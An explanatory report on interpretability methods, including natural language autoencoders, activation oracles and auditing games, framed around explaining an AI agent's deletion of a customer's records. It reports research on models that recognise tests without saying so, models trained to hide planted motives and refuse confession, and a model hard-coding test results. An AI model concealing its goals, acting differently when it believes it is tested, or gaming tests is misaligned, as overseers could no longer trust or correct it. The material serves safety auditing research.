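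That doesn't fully settle the matter, because a model might use the evidence to recognise a head and then recall its published role, and noise would disrupt that too. The difference matters for the phone company because nobody has published anything about its agent's deletion circuit, so an interpreter would have nothing to recall.

### Swapping weights instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines which positions it reads from, called KQ, and another that determines what information it passes on, called OV. The test exchanges each set separately and measures how far the model's predictions for the next word move. The distance between two heads is the average of the two effects:

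distance = ½ (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV)

A good grouping puts heads that are close to each other in the same group. For each head, a is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's *silhouette score* is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the score is 0.2. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

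Haklay and colleagues averaged these scores for five of the six circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems beat random grouping in every case, but their average scores stay close to zero. The agent fell furthest behind the experts on the box task, which has the largest circuit and the largest model. The single pass fell furthest behind them on the recipient task in GPT-2 Small, with a gap almost as wide on the box task. One circuit is too few to establish a trend, but the agent's result suggests that the method may do worse on still larger models.

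In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the experts, but in Pythia-160M the two were almost unrelated. Because results varied a lot from run to run, an operator without an answer key could use the silhouette score to select the most coherent of several runs. In the acronym circuit, the best runs had silhouette scores of up to 0.30, well above the score of the experts' own grouping.

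The measure covers only the grouping, though, so an interpreter that sorted the heads correctly but gave every group the wrong description would still get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Are neurons already clean?

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, returned in an essay to the question that the low scores of 2023 had left unanswered. He argues that most neurons were legible all along, and that researchers misread them because of poor tools and, in older models, flaws in the architecture. He calls this a "working hypothesis".

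Much of the case concerns InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model that had persuaded many researchers, including Cammarata, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. He also retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100% are in the new version.

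The evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many poles that appear to mix jobs developed gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

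In that example, someone who sees only the finished neuron might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, while someone who knows the neuron's history would count them as one function. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included, and he advises against relying on them too heavily.

The same news summary reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood, and objected that the essay makes the public think the field is further along than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata replied that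 some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a function someone can describe, while Hilton's figure is for how much of the whole computation anyone understands. In the toy network, a person can describe all three units exactly and still not know whether dormancy counts in favor of deletion.

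### Testing the claim

In November 2026 a companion paper put the essay's claim into a form that could fail. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write short descriptions. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
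- A model simulated each neuron's strong activations word by word. If switching a neuron off did 100 units of damage, of which at most 80 were restorable, the simulation would restore about 58, or 73% of the possible repair.
- A model wrote new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the weakest evidence. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a vague label such as "places in the American West" would do well for a neuron that detects Colorado. Texts about Utah would make a harder test. The simulation is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures something the model depends on. However, it covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions are most precise and neurons have most of their influence. They also accept that some neurons respond to unrelated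 things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An earlier automated label, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. Some neurons may therefore have seemed to mix unrelated concepts only because their labels described when they activate, not what they add to the output.

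Even if every neuron were legible, there would still be a great many to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, followed up another result from Tigges and colleagues. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied on each token had raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit. As models grew, the share fell but the number rose:

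| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B also held for the largest Gemma 3 model, and 3% of the active neurons were not understood, about 8,600 neurons would be unexplained for each token. A list of good labels would therefore still fall far short of explaining one decision. The claim that most neurons have one function could still be true, but inneratom-ai has not yet published a planned test of it.

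Clean neurons would not remove the mathematical limits on reading activations either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the list of numbers that layers pass along, but not in the neurons, where the interference would be too great. On that view, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if features overlap between layers as much as theorists fear.

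### From small circuits to frontier models

Tests against known answers are good at identifying bad interpreters. They showed that most of GPT-4's early labels failed and that Haklay's agent gained no measurable advantage from thousands of experiments. Good results are harder to generalise to other models, because the circuits with published answers are unrepresentative. They come from behaviours that people managed to explain, so they leave out whatever was too complicated. They are also small, and the largest of the six has 64 components. Attention heads are bigger units than neurons, but explaining 64 of them is still a very different task from explaining 286,000 neurons per token in Gemma 3, which is itself much smaller than the leading models.

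Haklay's agent received the list of components in advance, so it also skipped the search for them, which may be the hardest step. Adolfi and colleagues' proofs concern that search. To explain an unfamiliar decision such as Anna's deletion, the interpreter would first have to find the circuit, and even a perfect description of the wrong components would not help.

Publishing more circuits helps only for a while, because the answers soon become training data for later AI interpreters. Circuits built for testing avoid this problem as long as their answers stay private. AgenticInterpBench, a 2026 benchmark, provides 84 circuits with 163 annotated components. It offers far more variety than six tasks, but has only about two annotated components per circuit.

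Some of the field is moving towards questions without known answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at breaking networks down completely into understandable parts, but over the past year has turned towards uses that could improve safety within about 18 months. These include detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and researchers have no published circuit to check that against.

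## Models that describe activations in plain language

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that turns an activation into a short English text without anyone first choosing what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Anthropic now uses to audit new models before release. An investigator could apply it to the activation from the moment the phone company's agent chose to delete Anna's records and get a few paragraphs about that activation. Most of the specific details in those paragraphs would probably be false, though, and researchers disagree about what the rest would show.

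### From numbers to text and back

A natural language autoencoder starts from three copies of one language model. The first, the *target*, is the model under investigation and stays unchanged. The second, the *verbalizer*, takes an activation from one layer of the target and describes it in text. The activation enters the verbalizer where a word would normally go, inside a fixed prompt that requests a description. The third, the *reconstructor*, predicts the original activation from that text alone. It keeps the target's layers up to the one under study and adds a final linear step.

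Untrained copies do this badly, because a verbalizer has never met an activation in the place of a word. Training therefore has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.
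2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each into a guess. Descriptions that lead to closer guesses earn a higher reward, which makes similar descriptions more likely in future. Meanwhile the reconstructor learns to guess better from the descriptions it receives.

Both parts work to reduce the same loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

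Here h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reward for a single description is the negative of its squared reconstruction error. This formula does not require the text to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from it keep the text readable.

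Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / variance

The variance is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If the variance is 0.80 and the loss is 0.24, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70. This means the reconstructions remove 70% of the error that a constant guess would make, not that 70% of the text is true. The warm start alone reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

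### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is also a copy of the target that reads activations, but it has no reconstructor and answers a specific question, such as whether the activations represent the prompt as a test. The idea grew out of the question-answering decoder that *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) introduced. Developers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), the standard training combines the LatentQA conversations with yes-or-no questions and with predicting the words before or after an activation.

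A question focuses the oracle on what the investigator cares about, but the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Simply rewording a question changed scores by about 10%. These oracles had received little training, and Bauer and colleagues got answers that were less vague and less made-up by using better conversations and activations from several layers.

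An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason, by working out the input text and answering from that. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion and say it makes oracles hard to evaluate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to report a concept doesn't show that the activation lacks it.

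### Rabbits, mice and secret words

The best evidence that the descriptions relate to what a model computes comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The autoencoder's description at the line break, before the model had written the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

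The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation at the line break. The model then rhymed as intended, with "mouse" or "house", about half the time. Other attempts gave odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

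Adding anything that contains "mouse" might simply make the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. In it, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. The edit did not specify which number to produce. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

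Text inversion could still explain many good descriptions. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) ruled it out in one setting. The experiment used twelve fine-tuned copies of four open models, each of which hinted at a secret word (*moon*, *ship* or *snow*) without ever saying it. All the copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the words, so the text could not have revealed the answer. The verbalizers named the right word at 12 to 25% of the positions in those prompts, and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. They had been trained only on the original models, which is encouraging for a company whose agent is a fine-tuned copy of a public model.

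### Measuring unspoken test awareness

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Developers usually check whether a model openly mentions being tested, but a model can recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

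Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for awareness in the descriptions. They took 50 random positions from each of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if even one description referred to a test. Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they changed the conditions in three ways that should raise or lower its suspicion:

- **Tests against real use.** According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the measure detected awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. In the destructive-coding test the model never voiced any suspicion.
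- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that a test was under way and a matched control prompt. Pushing activations along it raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences were within noise.

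The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on the choice of 50 positions. If descriptions at different positions were independent, a rate of 26% would require only 0.6% of them to mention a test, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26. With 200 positions, the same 0.6% would give a rate of 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparisons. The measure also missed clear cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, even descriptions right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

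Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the three manipulations don't establish a belief. An activation that represents artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond the same way. Steering is the best reply, because its direction came from an explicit statement about testing, but the researchers inserted that content themselves. The result shows that the verbalizer can read such content when it is present, but doesn't show whether the model had it without steering.

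Donnelly and colleagues built a model for which the answer is known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When a prompt identified it as one of those models, it used the sign in its answers to 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of real chats. It did so for only 5% of a set of harmful requests, but for 94% when the prompt also said it was being evaluated. The model therefore seems to use the sign in response to the idea of being tested, not just to questions that look like an exam.

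The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a method that converts activations into likely words, and activation oracles. None did so reliably. All of these tools came from the original model, so they could not decode what the sign meant, but they were supposed to be able to detect a test. The researchers did not try natural language autoencoders. Doing so would be the most direct check yet on Anthropic's measure.

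### How much is made up

Claims about the text that the target was reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had another model compare each claim with the source. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, report that 64% of this autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for repeated themes when reading descriptions.

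The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, counted claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support. They also had a judge, who saw only the description, pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Continuation picked correctly |
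|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

Random guessing would pick the right continuation 10% of the time. A description can therefore be mostly confabulation and still contain a lot of information about the text.

When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas it stayed flat in the Claude models. Different judges and texts may explain some of the difference, and nobody has shown that larger models are the reason. All these figures are for claims about the input. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against a text, so their error rate is unknown. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the known rate as a minimum for claims about reasoning, which is a cautious assumption rather than a measurement.

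### Why training tolerates false claims

Zhang and Turner tested how much reconstruction depends on true descriptions by training two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One had a normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
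| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well, even though nearly everything it wrote was wrong. One probable reason is that Claude, even when told to lie, almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third autoencoder, trained only on the paragraph about that word, reached 0.67. A small true part may therefore account for most of the reconstruction, so the rest can be false with little effect. Training does remove wording that doesn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared within 100 steps.

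In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the released autoencoder for the same model. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic known to be present.

False claims can also help the reconstructor. In artificial settings where Dingeto knew the exact content of every activation, all five standard training runs developed *private codes*, false wording on which the reconstruction depends. A verbalizer might write "the customer lives in Paris" for every dormant account, and its reconstructor would learn to treat "Paris" as meaning "dormant". When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, most of the dependence on such wording disappeared.

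Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. None of these changes hurt reconstruction much, which is evidence against a code in the exact choice of words. But the tests can't rule out a code carried by the meaning of the descriptions, because a phrase like "lives in Paris" keeps its meaning when translated into French.

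### Remedies

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added an accuracy score from Claude Opus 4.8 to the training reward. Using the score throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the accuracy score throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Adding the score only for a final 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little extra vagueness.

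Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful to an auditor. They trained twelve autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, and scores on every test rose during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer and at showing when a historical text was written. Reconstruction, measured by FVE, kept improving throughout. They suggest that information an auditor wants may contribute little to reconstruction, so further training can replace it with information that contributes more. A developer who chose the version with the highest FVE could therefore get a worse auditing tool.

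Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task so that partial descriptions could be rewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" is informative, but it doesn't improve the usual reward. If the reconstructor guesses north, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, which averages 2, the same as guessing north without a description. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, "north or south" lets the reconstructor choose north over east. Across three models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, which is still a majority.

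Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that a linear probe can always read chosen facts from its activations. On a small language model, a separate probe then ranked a true claim about those facts above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. This gives an operator a check that doesn't depend on the verbalizer's text. However, the check covers only facts chosen in advance, and the effect wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developer maintains it. The check also shows only what the model stores, and the model's behaviour barely changed when Dingeto altered the stored facts.

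### The cost of reading every token

The Claude autoencoders write about 500 tokens for each activation, and the released autoencoders for open models average 130. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If the phone company's agent processed 20,000 tokens on the night of the deletion, describing every position with an open-model autoencoder would produce about 2.6 million tokens.

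Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which positions are worth reading. A simple rule based on the layout of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the reply, did better than most signals from inside the model. On three of four datasets, reading the top 5% of positions was 95.8% as successful as reading all of them. For the phone company, that would mean 1,000 descriptions, or 130,000 tokens. But the researchers fitted the rule to examples of a known threat, such as instructions hidden in a document, and there are no such examples for an unexpected deletion.

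Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. This helped reveal that a model had invented a record, because signs of the invention appeared at every position in the invented text. Averaging diluted the signs of secret words, which appeared mainly at one position. Either shortcut makes it practical to investigate after an event, but a check before each action would still either slow the agent down or leave most of its activations unread.

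### Identifying without describing

Šekrst and Geld's more basic objection is that the reconstruction score does not test whether a description is right about what an activation does. This would remain a problem even if the descriptions took little compute to produce and contained no invented details. Suppose a description reads, "This follows a request to close a phone line, and it makes the agent delete the records." The first half identifies the activation and the second half describes its effect, but the reconstructor may need only the first half. If someone replaced the second half with "and it makes the agent look up a price" and the reconstruction stayed the same, the score could not show which version was true. If the reconstruction did change, the score would still measure only how close it came to the original activation.

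Zhang and Turner's experiment supports them and goes further, because in it even the identifying claims could be almost entirely false without lowering the score much.

The steering experiments seem to count against the argument, because editing "rabbit" changed the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld answer that the word picked out a region of activation space, and that the researchers learned what the region does only by watching the model's output. They are right about the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high if the rhyme had stayed the same. But the experiment also tested whether the description predicted the effect of an edit, and the description did so about half the time. The argument therefore rules out treating reconstruction as proof of an explanation, but it does not refute explanations that also predict the effect of an edit.

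Even these predictions are fairly coarse. The same edit should work whether the model was planning a rhyme or merely represented rabbits strongly at that point. In the number experiment, the model might have believed that even numbers carried a penalty, or it might have responded to the edit as it would to an instruction. A failed edit is even harder to interpret, because the description may be wrong or the relevant information may be at another layer or position.

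Šekrst and Geld want developers to report the two kinds of claim separately and to test the second kind by editing the claim and steering the model with the difference. That proposal weakens their argument that no independent check exists for hidden goals or test awareness. Steering doesn't require access to what the model believes. It could show that a state described as suspicion changes how the model behaves in a test, even if it couldn't show that "suspicion" is the right word.

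### Leads in Anna's case

These descriptions can help most with the first of the three accountability questions, about the main factors in a decision, but they can only suggest candidates. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of 491, and Opus 4.6 ignored the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this. If descriptions from the night of the deletion kept mentioning a dormant account, the phone company would have a good reason to test whether dormancy affected the decision, but no proof yet that it did.

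Present evidence suggests that the second question, whether changing a factor would have changed the decision, can't be answered from the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tested something close to it. They showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked, and reran the last question without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge had to identify from the descriptions the cases where it had. Neither longer training nor their improved designs raised the judge's score after the first 100 steps, and a separate trial of counterfactual prediction supports the same conclusion. The company would still need to run the counterfactual test with Anna's email removed.

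For the third question, the company could compare descriptions of activations from the same step in Anna's and Ben's cases. If only Ben's mentioned the retention policy, the company would know where to start comparing the two runs. But a verbalizer can write different descriptions of the same activation, so the company would first need several descriptions of each activation to see whether the difference was more than chance.

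## Trials of whether internals help an AI investigator

A tool that describes activations is worth having if it makes an investigation more successful. Researchers call this improvement *uplift* and measure it by comparing the same investigator with and without the tool. Most trials use models with a planted secret, and tools that read activations have sometimes helped in these trials. A trial in August 2026 studied behaviour that nobody had planted and found no uplift from the same kinds of tools. Nobody planted the deletion of Anna's records either, so the phone company needs to know why the results differ.

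### A model with a planted motive

In an *auditing game*, an investigator has to find a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model. Marks and colleagues built a well-known target model for these games in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused it, describe two stages of training. The model was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

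To win, an investigator must discover that the model exploits known errors in reward models. Noticing the chocolate is not enough, because it is only a symptom of that behavior.

Anthropic had four teams of researchers play the game without knowing the answer, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of behaviour. Three teams won. People can play such a game only once, so Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents later that year. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching for incriminating text. An operator facing an unexpected behaviour wouldn't know which text to include in the autoencoder's training data.

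For their 2026 version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text only. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the published game. Anthropic reports that with the natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, the agent found the root cause in 12 to 15% of audits. Without that tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for errors in reward models.

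A fivefold improvement is substantial, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. If runs were independent, ten audits would have a 72 to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report. The operator would then have to recognise a correct report without a grader who knows the answer.

The game also favoured the tool in some ways. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the link to reward models. The verbalizer, as a copy of the target, had also learned the contents of the fake study, and its descriptions sometimes named the study. Some of what it wrote may therefore have come from memory rather than from the activation. This hardly matters when looking for a hidden motive, but it matters a great deal when explaining one decision, because the verbalizer could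 describe the motive from memory even if the motive had not influenced that decision.

When agents could search only the data from the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and mostly looked there, and the autoencoder did help them.

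### Fifty-six models with secrets

Results from a single target may not generalise. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives Anthropic researchers only praise and treats everyone else normally.

They planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They also taught secrecy in two ways. The milder method trained the model to imitate answers that kept the secret, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents originally confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stricter training reduced both rates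 to 1 or 2%.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right, so even a winning run could contain nine false alarms. Each tool had 16 runs on every model, or 896 in total:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
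| Target writes the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools neither read nor alter the target's activations. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and gives the investigator the results. For example, one method has the target write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic because the target produced users who said they worked there, and the investigator could compare how the target treated them and other people. On the two versions of this model with milder secrecy training, the investigator succeeded with this method in 15 of 16 runs and 14 of 16 runs, while none of the tools that read or alter activations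 helped.

How useful the activation tools were depended on how the researchers had trained the target. There were five of them: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which turns activations into likely words. Their average effect, compared with chat alone, was:

| Behaviour learned from | Secrecy training | Change in runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
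| Conversations | Milder | about 0 |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these figures average roughly zero, largely because of steering towards honesty. The other four tools average about 3 points better than chat, still far behind the best prompting tools. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and had stricter secrecy training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training produces models most like future frontier models.

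The investigator caused some of the failures. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can turn up the right evidence without making the agent more successful. On one model, trained to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder pointed to input and output formats in competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents also ignored good tools, and never used raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

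Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might use the same evidence better. But investigator strength can't fully explain weak results, because the next trial used much stronger investigators.

### A coding mistake nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use. They built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds unexpected answers and then runs counterfactual tests to explain them. In one case, it found that Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9.

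CHIVE handled the case in four steps:

1. **Sample.** Gemma answered the same prompt 30 times. Most prompts came from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers, flagged the mistake and wrote a yes-or-no question for detecting it. By that measure, 26 of the 30 answers were wrong.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edited the prompt in various ways and collected 30 new answers for each edit. When it renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, only 1 answer in 30 was wrong. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.
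4. **Verify.** Judge models checked whether the experiments supported the explanation, which was that Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues accepted that many such explanations are partly wrong, so they used only the measured results as an answer key. They turned individual edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between.

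The gap between the thresholds makes chance errors in the answer key less likely. With two sets of 30 answers and a true rate of 50% in both, the measured rates would typically differ by about 13 points through luck alone. Luck could therefore easily produce a change of 15 points but could hardly produce one of 50. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim was true. The false claims were also plausible, since each came from an edit that the investigating agent had thought worth trying.

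### No uplift from three tools

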